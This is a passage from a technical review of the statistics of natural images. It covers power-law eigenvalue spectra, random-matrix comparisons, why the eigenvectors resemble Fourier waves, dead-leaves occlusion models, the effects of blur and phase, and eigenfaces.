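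Karimian and colleagues guarded against this by stopping their fits at a quarter of the number of patches. Their CIFAR results allow a rough check, since the training sets had three times as many patches as the other two. If sampling were steepening the spectrum in the fitted range, the smaller sets would have clearly larger exponents. The exponents differ by at most 0.03, so sampling error probably matters little in that range.

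A power-law spectrum can bend even with unlimited samples. Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, studied artificial data built from hidden factors whose variances follow an exact power law. Each factor acts on all the observed variables with random weights. Because the factors' patterns overlap instead of being perpendicular, only the largest eigenvalues follow the power law. Measurement noise adds a floor that the small eigenvalues cannot fall below. Fleig proposes the model as a baseline, so that a spectrum counts as having further structure only if it departs from the prediction by more than chance. The theory has so far been tested only in simulations, so it gives reason for caution in interpreting bends generally but does not explain the ones in photographs.

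### A Gaussian model with matching eigenvalues

Levi and Oz make the strongest claim for random-matrix models of images. They computed spectra for CelebA, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and two collections of small grey pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). In each collection, the eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent of at most 1.5, starting at about rank 10 and ending abruptly at a higher rank. They left out the first ten or so eigenvalues because these are hard to interpret without knowing more about the pictures. A handful of isolated large eigenvalues is not surprising in itself, though, because a plain power law can produce them. In Fleig's simulations with 400 variables, a power law with exponent 1 produces eight, and one with exponent 1.5 produces thirteen.

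They then looked for artificial data with the same spectrum. They began with a table whose entries are

T_ij = 1 if i = j, and c|i − j|^a otherwise

Levi and Oz started with a Toeplitz matrix, in which each entry depends only on the distance between its row and column indices. They took its singular values, which for a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, and used them as the variances of independent Gaussian numbers. They then drew 50,000 artificial pictures and computed the sample covariance. Its eigenvalues fall with rank n as n^(−(1+a)), so setting a to 0.25 gives the exponent of 1.25 that they found for Fashion-MNIST. With suitable settings, the model reproduced the power-law part of the spectrum for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both in rank plots and in the eigenvalue density. The published version, *The Underlying Universal Statistical Structure of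 Natural Datasets* (2025), concludes that this kind of Gaussian model can replace the covariance matrices of natural images in the analysis of neural networks.

However, the Toeplitz matrix matches real collections only if a is positive, which makes its entries grow with distance, whereas the covariance of pixels in photographs falls with distance. For three features in a row, with a = 0.25 and c = 1, each feature has a variance of 1, neighbours have a covariance of 1, and the two end features have a covariance of 2^0.25, or about 1.19. No data can have this covariance matrix, because two quantities with variance 1 cannot have a covariance above 1. The pattern (1, 0, −1), scaled to unit length, would have a variance of 1 − 1.19 = −0.19, and the procedure gets a usable number only by dropping the sign.

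The magnitudes of the eigenvalues don't show whether correlation grows or falls with distance. Replacing each entry with 2 − |i − j|^0.25 gives a valid covariance matrix in which covariance falls with distance. The variances are 2, neighbours have covariance 1, and the two ends have covariance 0.81. The pattern (1, 0, −1) has eigenvalue 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 in this matrix. In the original matrix, where correlation grows with distance, it has eigenvalue −1.19 if we leave out the 1s on the diagonal. A good fit with positive a is therefore not evidence that correlations in images grow with distance.

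The distance |i − j| also measures separation in the list of pixels, not in the picture. In a CIFAR-10 picture, vertical neighbours are 32 places apart in the list, while the last pixel of one row comes just before the first pixel of the next row, which is at the opposite edge of the picture.

The features in the final model are uncorrelated because its Gaussian numbers are independent. A sample displayed as an image would be noise that is strongest in the top left corner and fades along the rows, whereas real pixel variances are roughly equal across the image. These differences don't matter if the aim is only to reproduce the eigenvalues, and Levi and Oz acknowledge that their analysis ignores spatial information. But the model cannot explain why photographs have the spectrum they do.

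### The spacing between eigenvalues

Levi and Oz also studied the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. For each pair of adjacent gaps, they divided the smaller by the larger to get a ratio r between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues 10, 7 and 5.5, for example, have gaps of 3 and 1.5, so r = 0.5. Physicists use the average of r to classify the energy levels of quantum systems.

Atas, Bogomolny and colleagues (2012), in *The distribution of the ratio of consecutive level spacings in random matrix ensembles*, calculated the expected value of this average. It is 0.386 for unrelated levels, which fall like random points on a line. For symmetric matrices of random numbers it is higher, at 0.536 in their exact calculation for 3 × 3 matrices and 0.5307 in simulations of large ones, because the eigenvalues of such matrices rarely come close together. For example, the eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal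 entries a and c and off-diagonal entries b differ by √((a − c)² + 4b²). They coincide only if a equals c and b is zero, and random numbers almost never satisfy both conditions.

The image collections, the Gaussian model and plain static all give the random-matrix value, so the spacing statistic r cannot distinguish photographs from noise. It also does not test the power law, since Atas and colleagues show that r does not depend on the density of the eigenvalues. For example, in Levi and Oz's *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023), the turbulence data follow a single power law and the chaotic data need several exponents, yet both give the same spacing result.

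Sampling alone may well account for the random-matrix pattern. In an exact power law, neighbouring gaps between eigenvalues are almost equal, so their ratio r is close to 1. Gaussian sampling gives each large eigenvalue a relative error of about √(2/T), or 0.6% for 50,000 pictures. With an exponent of 1.3, neighbouring eigenvalues differ by about 1.3/n of their size, so from around rank 200 onwards the error is larger than the gap and would scramble any original spacing. Levi and Oz's own comparison supports this explanation, because the eigenvalues of their Gaussian model show the pattern only when they are estimated from a sample. They leave open whether the pattern in images comes from sampling or from the images' correlations.

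Levi and Oz measured how r, the fitted exponent and the covariance matrix changed as they added pictures. All three settled near their final values when the number of pictures roughly equaled the number of features, which for Fashion-MNIST is about 800 of its 60,000 training pictures. A modest sample can therefore be enough to estimate the exponent, but not the individual small eigenvalues. With equal numbers of pictures and features, the eigenvalues of static still range from 0 to 4.

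### Testing the whole density

Hillman's blog post applies a stricter test, comparing the full density of CIFAR-10's eigenvalues with the Silverstein prediction for a power law. Hillman used the actual value of q, took the exponent from the largest eigenvalues, and adjusted only the point where the true power law stops. The method worked well on artificial power-law data, where the measured density scattered evenly around the prediction.

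For raw CIFAR-10 pictures, the agreement was very poor. After an initial power-law stretch, the eigenvalues fall more like a geometric sequence, each a fixed fraction of the one before. Hillman concluded that sampling alone does not explain the tail. The Marchenko–Pastur limits support this, because they imply that sampling at this size could reduce the eigenvalues by a factor of at most about 1.8.

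Hillman then passed the pictures through a random layer like those in simple neural networks. The layer multiplied each picture's 3,072 values by a fixed table of random numbers to produce 10,000 features, then applied a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The spectrum of these features closely fits a power law with an exponent of about 1.22 over most of its range. Multiplication alone would have left at most 3,072 nonzero eigenvalues, so the additional dimensions come from the ReLU. Paquette and colleagues proved that a power law in the leading eigenvalues persists through a similar random layer. This is consistent with the exponent staying close to the pixels' 1.3, but it does not explain why the rest of the spectrum moves closer to a power law.

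At small eigenvalues, the measured density still swings above and below the theory about once for every tenfold change in eigenvalue. Hillman suggests that the data might repeat their structure only at certain fixed ratios of scale, but says it is unclear what that would mean for images. Only two swings are visible, so it is too early to look for an explanation. MNIST still fitted the theory poorly even with the random layer.

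This analysis is by one researcher, Hillman, who describes it as a first project in machine learning. Hillman judges the fits by eye and gives no numerical measure of error. The failure on raw images is better supported than the success after the random layer, because Karimian and colleagues independently found that the tails of patch spectra fall faster than a power law. The success needs to be repeated with other layers and image collections, and it applies to the layer's outputs rather than to the pixels.

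The poor fit to raw CIFAR-10 is consistent with the good fits over limited ranges. A power law fits the first 200 modes of CIFAR-10 well, and these hold most of the variance but are a small fraction of the eigenvalues. A density plot gives every eigenvalue equal weight, so a test of the whole density mostly tests the remaining modes, which Paquette and colleagues' fits leave out and which a power law describes badly. Levi and Oz's density comparison succeeded because it covered only the power-law range, which for Fashion-MNIST is about 380 of 784 eigenvalues.

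### What equal eigenvalues leave open

A model whose eigenvalues perfectly match those of a photograph collection may still assign the variance to different patterns. In the ring of four pixels, for example, swapping the eigenvalues of the uniform and alternating patterns, 3.3 and 0.1, leaves the list of eigenvalues unchanged. Each pixel still has variance 1, and opposite pixels still have covariance 0.7, but the covariance of neighbours changes from 0.8 to −0.8. The pictures in this new collection are mostly checkerboards. *Spectral Density of Sample Covariance Matrices of Colored Noise* (2008) reports that, for signals in general, reassigning the strengths among frequencies leaves the density of the sample eigenvalues unchanged.

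The eigenvalues are enough for some purposes. Levi and Oz give the example of a linear model that learns to reproduce a randomly chosen weighted sum of the pixels. Because the target has no particular relation to any eigenvector, how the training error changes depends, to a good approximation, only on the eigenvalues. In real tasks, the eigenvectors also matter if the labels depend more on some of them than on others, as they would if two classes differed only in fine detail.

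A match between the measured spectrum and a random-matrix model does not show that the images are Gaussian. Even with the correct eigenvectors, a Gaussian model would produce only noise without edges. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* argues that networks that classify images successfully must be using correlations beyond those in the covariance matrix.

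## Why the eigenvectors resemble waves and the eigenvalues follow a power

For photographs, the assumption of stationarity nearly determines the eigenvectors, whereas the eigenvalues alone do not. If the assumption holds and the picture has no borders, waves are a valid set of eigenvectors. The eigenvalues then follow a power law in rank whenever power follows one in frequency, so most of what needs explaining is why power follows a power law in frequency.

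### From stationarity to waves

In a row of N pixels whose ends are joined, the last pixel sits next to the first. Under stationarity, pixels p and p + s have the same covariance c(s) for every p. The covariance matrix is then circulant, meaning that each row is a shifted copy of the row above, as in the ring of four pixels in the first section.

Now multiply this matrix by a wave with f cycles, v_p = cos(2πfp/N). Entry p of the result is

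(C v)_p = Σ_s c(s) cos(2πf(p + s)/N)

The identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B splits each term in two. Covariance is the same in both directions, so c(s) = c(−s), while the sine changes sign. The sine parts therefore cancel in pairs and leave

(C v)_p = [Σ_s c(s) cos(2πfs/N)] · cos(2πfp/N)

The bracket does not depend on p, so the result is the original wave times a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue λ(f). The sine wave with f cycles has the same eigenvalue. Since an eigenvalue is the variance of the images along its eigenvector, λ(f) is also the power spectrum at f.

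As in the ring, the smoothest waves have the largest eigenvalues. Because c(s) falls slowly, it hardly changes over one cycle of a fine wave, so the positive and negative halves of the cosine nearly cancel and leave a small eigenvalue.

Jiang, Bigot and Provenzi (2020), in *Commutativity of spatiochromatic covariance matrices in natural image statistics*, give the two-dimensional version. They join the top of the picture to the bottom as well as the left to the right, which makes the covariance matrix a circulant arrangement of blocks that are circulant themselves. The eigenvectors are waves with u cycles across and v cycles down. For a picture W pixels wide and H pixels high,

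λ(u, v) = Σ_s Σ_t c(s, t) cos(2π(us/W + vt/H))

where c(s, t) is the covariance of two pixels s columns and t rows apart.

### From frequency to rank

The integer pairs (u, v) and (−u, −v) share two modes, a cosine and a sine, so there is one mode per pair. In a square image, the frequency of a mode is f = √(u² + v²). On a grid, the pairs with frequencies up to f lie within a circle of radius f, so there are about πf² such modes. For f = 8, the exact count is 197 and the formula gives 201.

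If power depends only on frequency and falls as frequency rises, ranking the modes by variance is the same as ranking them by frequency. The n-th mode then has a frequency of about √(n/π), and

λ_n = S(f) ∝ f^(−γ) ∝ n^(−γ/2)

so α = γ/2, the rule behind the earlier rough estimates from Fourier spectra. With γ = 2, doubling the frequency divides the power by 4 and multiplies the rank by 4, so α is 1. A γ of 2.4 gives 1.2.

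The factor of 2 comes from the two dimensions of the picture. Nicoletti, Suweis and Maritan (2020), in *Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group*, derive the general rule, α = γ/d in d dimensions. Their simulations provide a check on it, including one of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. At the temperature where the model's correlations follow a power law, the exact solution in two dimensions has γ = 7/4, so α should be 0.875, and they measured 0.88 ± 0.03.

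The exponents of 1.29 and 1.35 that Paquette and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 correspond to a γ of about 2.6 or 2.7, which is steeper than the average of 2.4 in Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao's photographs but within their range of 1.6 to 3.0. Lost fine detail probably explains only part of the difference, because even if the first 200 modes were all brightness waves, they would reach only about 8 cycles per picture, half the frequency of the finest wave running straight across. The subjects may matter more, since many of the pictures show a single object that fills much of the frame.

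For 16-pixel CIFAR-10 patches, the exponent in the tail of the spectrum, after the break, is 2.05, which corresponds to a γ of about 4.1. None of the 135 photographs has a spectrum that steep, so something other than the scene must be weakening the finest waves.

### Scale invariance

The oldest explanation of the frequency law is that the visible world has no preferred scale. Ruderman and Bialek argue that a scene contains objects at all distances, so no particular angular size should stand out.

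If enlarging every photograph to twice its size leaves the statistics of the collection unchanged, then every octave must hold the same total variance, because enlargement moves the waves between f and 2f down to the octave between f/2 and f. The totals are equal only if γ = 2. Field tested this property by computing the total variance in each octave.

A weaker assumption allows the overall contrast to change by a fixed factor with each enlargement. The variance per octave then rises or falls steadily. The spectrum is still a power law, but the assumption doesn't fix the value of γ. Ruderman and Bialek's histograms test only this weaker version, because they rescaled the histograms to the same spread before comparing them. Their measured γ of 1.81 implies that each octave holds about 14% more variance than the next coarser one. With γ = 2.4, it would hold about 24% less.

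The premise that images have no preferred scale is also only roughly true of most photographs. Ruderman and Bialek avoided nearby objects, whereas portrait photographers stand where the face fills the frame. Collections of faces therefore have a preferred scale, and the argument does not imply a γ of 2 for them.

### Objects that hide one another

A second line of work models images as collections of objects. In the "dead leaves" model, an image is made of flat shapes, usually disks, that fall at random positions and cover whatever lies beneath them. Each shape has a single brightness, chosen at random and independently of the others. Ruderman used this model in *Origins of scaling in natural images* (1997) to explain the frequency law.

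Two pixels in such a picture show either the same leaf, with the same brightness, or different leaves, with unrelated brightnesses. As Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, point out, the covariance at distance q is therefore the variance of a pixel times the probability that both pixels show the same leaf:

C(q) = C(0) · P_same(q)

The two pixels show the same leaf if the last leaf to land on either of them covered both. The probability of this is P_same = P₂/(P₁ + P₂), where P₂ is the chance that a new leaf covers both pixels and P₁ is the chance that it covers exactly one. When q is much larger than the smallest leaves, P₁ barely depends on q and P₂ is much smaller than P₁, so C(q) is roughly proportional to P₂.

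A leaf of diameter s covers a given pixel with a probability proportional to s², and it can cover both only if s is greater than q. If the number of leaves of diameter s falls as s^(−(3+η)), where η is a small positive number, then apart from a constant that depends on the shape of the leaves,

P₂(q) ∝ ∫_q^∞ s² · s^(−(3+η)) ds ∝ q^(−η)

For a wave of frequency f, the sum for λ comes mainly from pixels within a distance of about 1/f. The area of that region is proportional to 1/f², and the covariance at that distance is proportional to f^η, so the spectrum is S(f) ∝ f^(−(2−η)).

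*Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese, 2012) restates this result, which is Ruderman's. When they simulated leaves with a size exponent of 3.2 (η = 0.2), the covariance fell with distance at close to the predicted power of −0.2. The predicted γ is 1.8, almost exactly the value for the New Jersey wood.

Lee and colleagues show that strict scale invariance requires a size exponent of 3, the case η = 0. At that exponent, the integral is finite only if the leaves have a largest size, and the covariance falls as the logarithm of distance. Without a largest size, a single leaf would nearly always fill the picture. The model also needs a smallest size, because otherwise microscopic leaves would cover everything. These limits make the pictures only approximately scale-invariant, even when the exponent is 3. For radii from an eighth of a pixel to 2,048 pixels, Lee and colleagues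 calculated an η of 0.14, and thus a γ of 1.86.

Lee and colleagues compared simulated pictures with about 4,000 photographs from the Netherlands. The two agreed well at distances from 2 to 32 pixels, with η = 0.16 in the simulations and 0.19 in the photographs. At distances beyond about a tenth of the picture's width, the covariance in the photographs fell in a straight line, which the model does not predict. Lee and colleagues suspect that the sky causes this. Jiang and colleagues found an exponential decline between 70 and 280 pixels in their own photographs, which are 1,936 pixels wide. The covariance dropped by only about 37% over that range, and an exponential is almost straight over such a small drop, so the two studies may have measured the same thing. A departure at long distances mostly affects the lowest frequencies, and hence the first few modes.

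The formula requires a size exponent above 3, so it covers only values of γ below 2 and excludes the average photograph, which has a γ of 2.4. Lee and colleagues could still match steeper spectra by changing other parts of the model. Squares with sides from 2 to 2,048 pixels gave a γ of about 2.3, similar to that of the buildings, signs and cars in a set of British photographs. Thin ellipses gave about 1.8, similar to that of the vegetation. Both sets of shapes followed the cubic law, so the slope depends on more than the size exponent. This flexibility is useful for making realistic artificial pictures, but it makes agreement with a particular measured slope weaker evidence for the model.

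The model also derives the spectrum's power law from another power law, the distribution of object sizes, which it does not explain. Lee and colleagues obtain the cubic law for those sizes by assuming scale invariance.

### Edges or sizes?

The rival explanation attributes the spectrum to edges. Along a line that crosses a sharp step in brightness, power falls as 1/f², regardless of the size of the objects on either side. If edges alone determined the spectrum, any picture with sharp edges would have γ = 2.

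In two dimensions, however, a straight edge has power only in the direction that crosses it. Averaging over all directions spreads this power around a circle whose length grows with f. This adds another factor of 1/f, so a single edge gives γ = 3. Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz (2001) build on this value in *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*. The power spectrum of a region of constant brightness has a slope of −3 at wavelengths much shorter than the region and a slope of 0 at much longer ones. The slope for a whole image is a weighted average over its regions. They argue that a slope near −2 is therefore unsurprising for many different distributions of region size.

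For the average to be exactly −2, though, two thirds of the weight would have to fall on regions with a slope of −3. The line would stay straight over several octaves only if that share stayed the same as frequency rose and smaller regions came to dominate. This happens when region sizes follow a power law. Other size distributions bend the curve, but perhaps too gently to notice over a short range.

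In *Scaling and Power Spectra of Natural Images*, Millane, Alzaidi and Hsiao simulated pictures 512 pixels wide, filled with opaque disks whose sizes followed various power laws. They found that γ was about 2.8 whatever the size exponent. But the distribution of sizes could hardly have mattered in this test, because their smallest disks were 20 pixels across and they fitted the slope only at wavelengths of up to about 20 pixels, where every disk is already close to its slope of −3. When they gave the disks soft borders, γ rose to between 4.0 and 4.6 and the spectra were no longer straight, which is good evidence that sharp edges keep the high-frequency end from falling faster. Millane and colleagues conclude that edges are necessary and that power-law sizes extend the range over which the line is straight.

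Zylberberg and colleagues calculate the effects of leaf size and opacity separately. If all the leaves have the same diameter, the covariance is exactly zero beyond that diameter, so it cannot follow a power law however sharp the edges are. If the sizes follow a power law, making the leaves transparent only multiplies the covariance by a constant, except at distances close to the size of the smallest leaf. For example, when every leaf lets through 75% of what lies beneath it, the covariance is a quarter of its value for opaque leaves. They suggest that this is why mammograms, which are X-ray images of partly transparent tissue, also have power-law spectra.

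A wide, power-law range of object sizes better explains why the line is straight over a long range, while edges mainly affect its slope at fine scales. Neither effect requires objects to hide one another.

### How photographs depart from the derivation

Real pictures violate most of the assumptions above, some with more consequence than others.

Borders change the waves but have little effect on the exponent. In a row of three pixels with free ends, let each pixel have variance 1, neighbours covariance 0.8 and the two ends covariance 0.7. The eigenvectors are (1, 1.04, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1.92, 1), with eigenvalues of 2.53, 0.30 and 0.17. The first is slightly larger in the middle because the middle pixel has two neighbours and each end pixel has one. The second is half a cycle, light at one end and dark at the other, which cannot fit on a closed ring. A long ring has two modes for each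 whole number of cycles, and an open row has about one for each half cycle, so both have nearly the same number of modes below a given frequency. The standard way of computing a power spectrum treats opposite borders as neighbours. If the left side of a photograph is bright and the right side dark, the calculation adds a sharp edge that is not in the scene.

Aligned images depart further from stationarity. In a collection of centred faces, two pixels on the cheek have a different covariance from two pixels the same distance apart across the edge of an eye. Covariance therefore depends on position, and the eigenvectors reflect the layout of a face. The derivation does not predict the exact form of these eigenvectors or the exponent of their eigenvalues. Patches cut from random positions are much closer to stationary, because each pixel in a patch can come from almost anywhere in the photograph.

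By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, if all the entries of a covariance matrix are positive, the weights of its first eigenvector all have the same sign, whether or not the image statistics are stationary. The first eigenvector of any collection in which every pair of pixels tends to brighten together, for instance because the lighting varies, therefore doesn't alternate between light and dark, though its weights need not be equal.

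Gravity puts the sky at the top of most outdoor pictures and the ground at the bottom, so a pattern that is light above and dark below has more variance than the same pattern turned on its side. Jiang and colleagues removed 31 of their 732 photographs because large areas of sky gave them a different covariance structure. The slope of the spectrum also differs between parts of a scene. In the British photographs, Lee and colleagues estimated a γ of 1.8 for vegetation, 2.3 for man-made objects, 1.4 for roads and 1.0 for sky. The sky value may be low partly because clear sky has so little contrast that camera noise, which has a flat spectrum, makes up much of the signal. A mixture of power laws can only become shallower towards high frequencies, where the shallowest component dominates, so mixing scene types cannot explain why the measured spectra get steeper.

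Horizons, tree trunks and walls concentrate power in horizontal and vertical directions, which changes the order of the modes. As long as the collection is stationary, the eigenvectors are still waves, but a vertical stripe pattern can rank ahead of a slightly coarser diagonal one. The eigenvalue exponent α is still γ/2 unless γ differs between directions. If the power in direction θ is A(θ)f^(−γ), the modes with variance above λ lie inside the curve f = (A(θ)/λ)^(1/γ) instead of a circle. As λ falls, the curve keeps its shape and the area inside it grows as λ^(−2/γ), just as a circle's would.

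In colour pictures, the covariance at each separation is a 3 × 3 table for red, green and blue. Under stationarity each mode is still a wave, but it also has a colour. The modes separate into families, such as brightness, blue against yellow and red against green, only if the tables at all separations have the same eigenvectors. They do exactly when the tables commute, meaning that multiplying any two of them in either order gives the same result. Jiang and colleagues found that the tables for unprocessed camera images do not quite commute, so the colour mixture changes somewhat with frequency. The departure is probably modest, since the logarithm of the covariance fell at similar rates in the three channels, by 0.00228 per pixel for red, 0.00222 for green and 0.00210 for blue. Colour families that fall off at the same rate leave α unchanged.

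Blur that is uniform across the picture doesn't change the shape of the waves, but it weakens the fine ones. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of half a pixel removes about 9% of the power at a tenth of a cycle per pixel, but 92% at half a cycle per pixel, the highest frequency possible along a row of pixels. Such a blur multiplies power by a factor of the form exp(−kf²), where k depends on the width of the blur. Because rank grows as f², this factor shrinks by the same proportion with each further mode. The eigenvalues would then follow a power law at first and fall almost geometrically later, which is the shape Hillman found for raw CIFAR-10. The match suggests that blur may cause the decline, though compression and resizing could produce a similar one.

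*Multiscale relevance of natural images* gives some support to this division between scene and camera. It divides a photograph from Botswana's Okavango Delta into fifteen patches, some of smooth sky and others of branches and grass. At low frequencies, γ was 2.0 ± 0.1. The spectrum's shape at high frequencies did not depend on what the patch showed, so the paper attributes it to camera calibration, blur and processing.

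### What the power spectrum leaves out

A wave in a picture has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. For one frequency in a row of pixels,

a_f cos(2πfp/N) + b_f sin(2πfp/N) = R_f cos(2πfp/N − φ_f)

where R_f is the strength and φ_f the phase. The power spectrum records the average of R_f² and discards φ_f. At a sharp edge, waves of many frequencies line up so that they all rise at the same point. If we keep their strengths and choose their phases at random, the rises scatter across the picture and the edge disappears.

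The covariance matrix contains no record of how the crests of different waves line up, because the average product of two different waves is zero in a stationary collection. For example, suppose each picture in a collection is grey except for one pixel at a random position, which is light or dark with equal chance. No two pixels differ from grey in the same picture, so the covariance between any two different pixels is zero. Pure static of the right strength has the same covariance matrix.

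The edgeless noise mentioned in the first section, which looks like soft clouds, can likewise share every eigenvector and eigenvalue with a collection of photographs. In Zylberberg and colleagues' leaf images, the covariance keeps its form when the leaves are made transparent, even though the appearance changes considerably. Opaque leaves make a collage with crisp outlines, but at 75% transparency the picture starts to look like this noise.

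People notice the difference, and researchers can measure their sensitivity to it. In the experiments in *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, observers had to tell natural-looking textures from noise with the same power at every spatial frequency, and the experimenters reduced the amount of natural structure until observers could barely tell the two apart. Researchers who study generative models similarly use phase-scrambled pictures to help distinguish between what a model learns from covariance and what it learns from everything else.

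## What the leading and trailing eigenvectors look like

To print an eigenvector as a picture, we can show zero weights in mid-grey, positive ones lighter and negative ones darker. Writing out C v = λ v shows where the pattern comes from:

v = (1/(λT)) Σ_t c_t (x(t) − m)

Here x(t) is picture t, m is the mean image and c_t is the coefficient of picture t on this mode. The sum adds pictures with positive coefficients and subtracts those with negative ones, so a mode resembles the difference between two groups of pictures. For example, a mode that is light at the top and dark at the bottom separates pictures with a bright sky from pictures with a dark upper half. The formula holds for every mode with nonzero variance.

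### Varied photographs

A three-by-three grid of grey pixels is enough to show the usual order of the modes. The open row of three pixels in the previous section had a nearly uniform mode, a gradient, and a mode in which the middle pixel has the opposite sign to the ends, with eigenvalues of 2.53, 0.30 and 0.17. Suppose the covariance of two pixels in the grid is a horizontal factor times a vertical factor, each with the same values as the row's covariance. Each mode of the grid is then the product of one row pattern running across and one running down, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues.

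| Modes | Pattern | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly uniform | 6.42 | 71% |
| 2 and 3 | Light on one side, dark on the opposite side | 0.76 each | 8.4% each |
| 4 and 5 | Middle row or column against the outer two | 0.42 each | 4.7% each |
| 6 | Light in two opposite corners, dark in the other two | 0.09 | 1.0% |
| 7 and 8 | Light-dark-light along one side, the reverse along the opposite side | 0.05 each | 0.6% each |
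| 9 | Checkerboard | 0.03 | 0.3% |

The eigenvectors of varied photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, follow much the same order. The first is overall brightness. Gradients from top to bottom and from left to right come soon after, followed by patterns with more and more cycles. The two gradients have equal eigenvalues in the grid, but in outdoor pictures the sky adds variance to the top-to-bottom one. CIFAR-10 pictures tend to have their subject in the middle, which probably raises the rank of patterns that contrast the centre with the surroundings.

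Colour modes appear among the brightness modes. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao, who cut patches of three by three pixels from twelve pictures of foliage. They converted each pixel to the responses of the eye's three types of cone cell and took logarithms, giving 27 numbers per patch. The leading modes varied in brightness, followed by a blue-yellow family and then a red-green family, and no mode mixed the families. Jiang and colleagues also describe an earlier study of eight colour pictures, which found similar colour axes in ordinary camera pixels. The red, green and blue values varied most in their average, and the other two axes set red against blue and green against red and blue.

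A coarse colour pattern can still outrank a fine brightness pattern. The mode that contrasts orange with blue in ImageNet's validation images accounts for 3.3% of the variance, which would put it at about rank 5 in a power law with an exponent of 1.3.

Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, checked the order from coarse to fine over the whole ranking. They indexed each Fourier wave by its frequency rounded down, so index 5 covers frequencies from 5 up to 6. For each eigenvector, they found the index at which the pictures' component along it was strongest. Later eigenvectors matched higher indices. Wavelets, which are short wave packets that each cover only part of the picture, gave the same result. Because the comparison uses only the strongest index, it supports the ordering but doesn't show that each eigenvector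 is close to a pure wave.

In the same paper, Ramesh and colleagues report that the first five modes of CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance. This looks wrong, because those modes would account for about 53% under a power law with an exponent of 1.3. Leaving the mean image in the data would give roughly 90%, because the average pixel is far from black, but they describe subtracting the mean in their methods section.

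### Aligned faces

When every picture shows a face in the same position, the eigenvectors look like faces. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, call an eigenface "a sort of ghostly face". It differs from uniform grey wherever the training faces differ, and does not necessarily correspond to a feature such as an eye or a nose. In many of their tests, they used 16 pictures and kept seven eigenfaces. Subtracting the mean from 16 pictures leaves at most 15 eigenvectors with nonzero variance.

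The modes look like faces because each eigenvector v is a weighted sum of the pictures. If the eyes are in the same place in every picture, they are in the same place in any such sum. With 16 pictures, even the last of the 15 modes is a blend of faces, so we can tell little about what a mode encodes from its resemblance to a face.

The leading eigenvectors depend on what varies across the collection. CelebA pictures include hair and some background, so their leading eigenvectors should mostly reflect lighting, background, hair and the turn of the head, which all change large areas of the picture at once.

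In *Principal Component Analysis of Gender, Ethnicity, Age, and Identity of Face Images*, Buchala, Davey and colleagues first removed much of this variation from 2,670 greyscale frontal photographs from the standard FERET collection. They lined up the eyes, cropped away most of the hair and evened out the brightness. They then scored each mode by how far apart groups of people lay along it, relative to the spread within each group. Men and women differed most along mode 3, followed by mode 4. Ethnic groups differed most along mode 6, and younger and older people along mode 10.

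Buchala and colleagues found it hard to tell what an eigenface encoded by looking at it, so they started from the average face and changed one coefficient at a time, from six standard deviations below the average to six above. Mode 3 changed the complexion, the length of the nose and the hair on the forehead. Mode 4 changed the thickness of the eyebrows and the smile. Women in the collection smiled more often than men, so mode 4 separates the sexes partly by how people posed. Hardly any real face would lie six standard deviations from the average, so these pictures exaggerate each mode's effect on real photographs.

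The rank at which a property appears also depends on how the images are cropped. In an earlier collection that included hair, Buchala and colleagues found that mode 2, which mainly captured the hair, was the most informative about sex. Modes do not correspond one-to-one with properties. Mode 3 was also the second most informative about age, but it separated young men from old men, while young and old women overlapped almost completely.

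Information about identity is spread over more modes. For the 358 people with at least three photographs each, many of the first 100 modes carried a little information about who the person was, and none carried much. O'Toole and colleagues had already proposed an explanation in the early 1990s. Features that distinguish the sexes are common to many faces, so they add a lot to the variance of the collection and appear in the leading modes, while the details of one person's face add very little. Craw, Costen and colleagues (1995), in *Automatic Face Recognition*, cite a 1994 result from O'Toole's group that eigenfaces 20 to 55 captured individual identity better than the first ones, even for people whose pictures had not been used to compute the eigenfaces.

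In these results, information about identity appears in later modes than information about sex, but well before the finest detail. Buchala and colleagues' pictures have 4,875 pixels, so rank 55 is within the first 2% of the possible modes.

### Why face spectra fall faster

In *Artists portray human faces with the Fourier statistics of complex natural scenes*, Redies, Hänisch and colleagues (2007) measured an average γ of 3.26 in one collection of face photographs and 3.54 in another, compared with 2.03 in 208 natural scenes. They note that close-ups of simple objects generally have steep spectra, citing Torralba and Oliva's (2003) comparison of image categories among other evidence. A close-up of a face is mostly smooth skin, whereas a landscape has leaves, branches and stones of many sizes.

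The background affects γ for the same reason. The collection with the lower γ showed people in front of an office or laboratory, and the other showed them against a plain bright wall. When Redies and colleagues replaced the office background with white in 30 pictures, the average γ rose from 3.28 to 3.57.

Artists' portraits help to separate the effect of a face's layout on the spectrum from the effect of its surface. γ averaged only 2.12 in 306 drawings and prints, cropped so that the faces were about as large as in the photographs, and 2.89 in 141 oil paintings. All of these portraits have eyes, noses and mouths in the usual places, so layout alone cannot make the spectrum steep. Redies and colleagues suggest that artists prefer the statistics of natural scenes. A simpler possibility is that pen strokes and hatching add fine detail that skin lacks, which would also explain why oil paintings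 fall between drawings and photographs.

Resolution may explain a small part of the difference between faces and scenes. The office photographs were 480 pixels wide before enlargement, so they could not contain waves finer than 240 cycles per picture, but the fit included frequencies up to 256. The measured points stay close to a straight line, so this probably had little effect on the slope.

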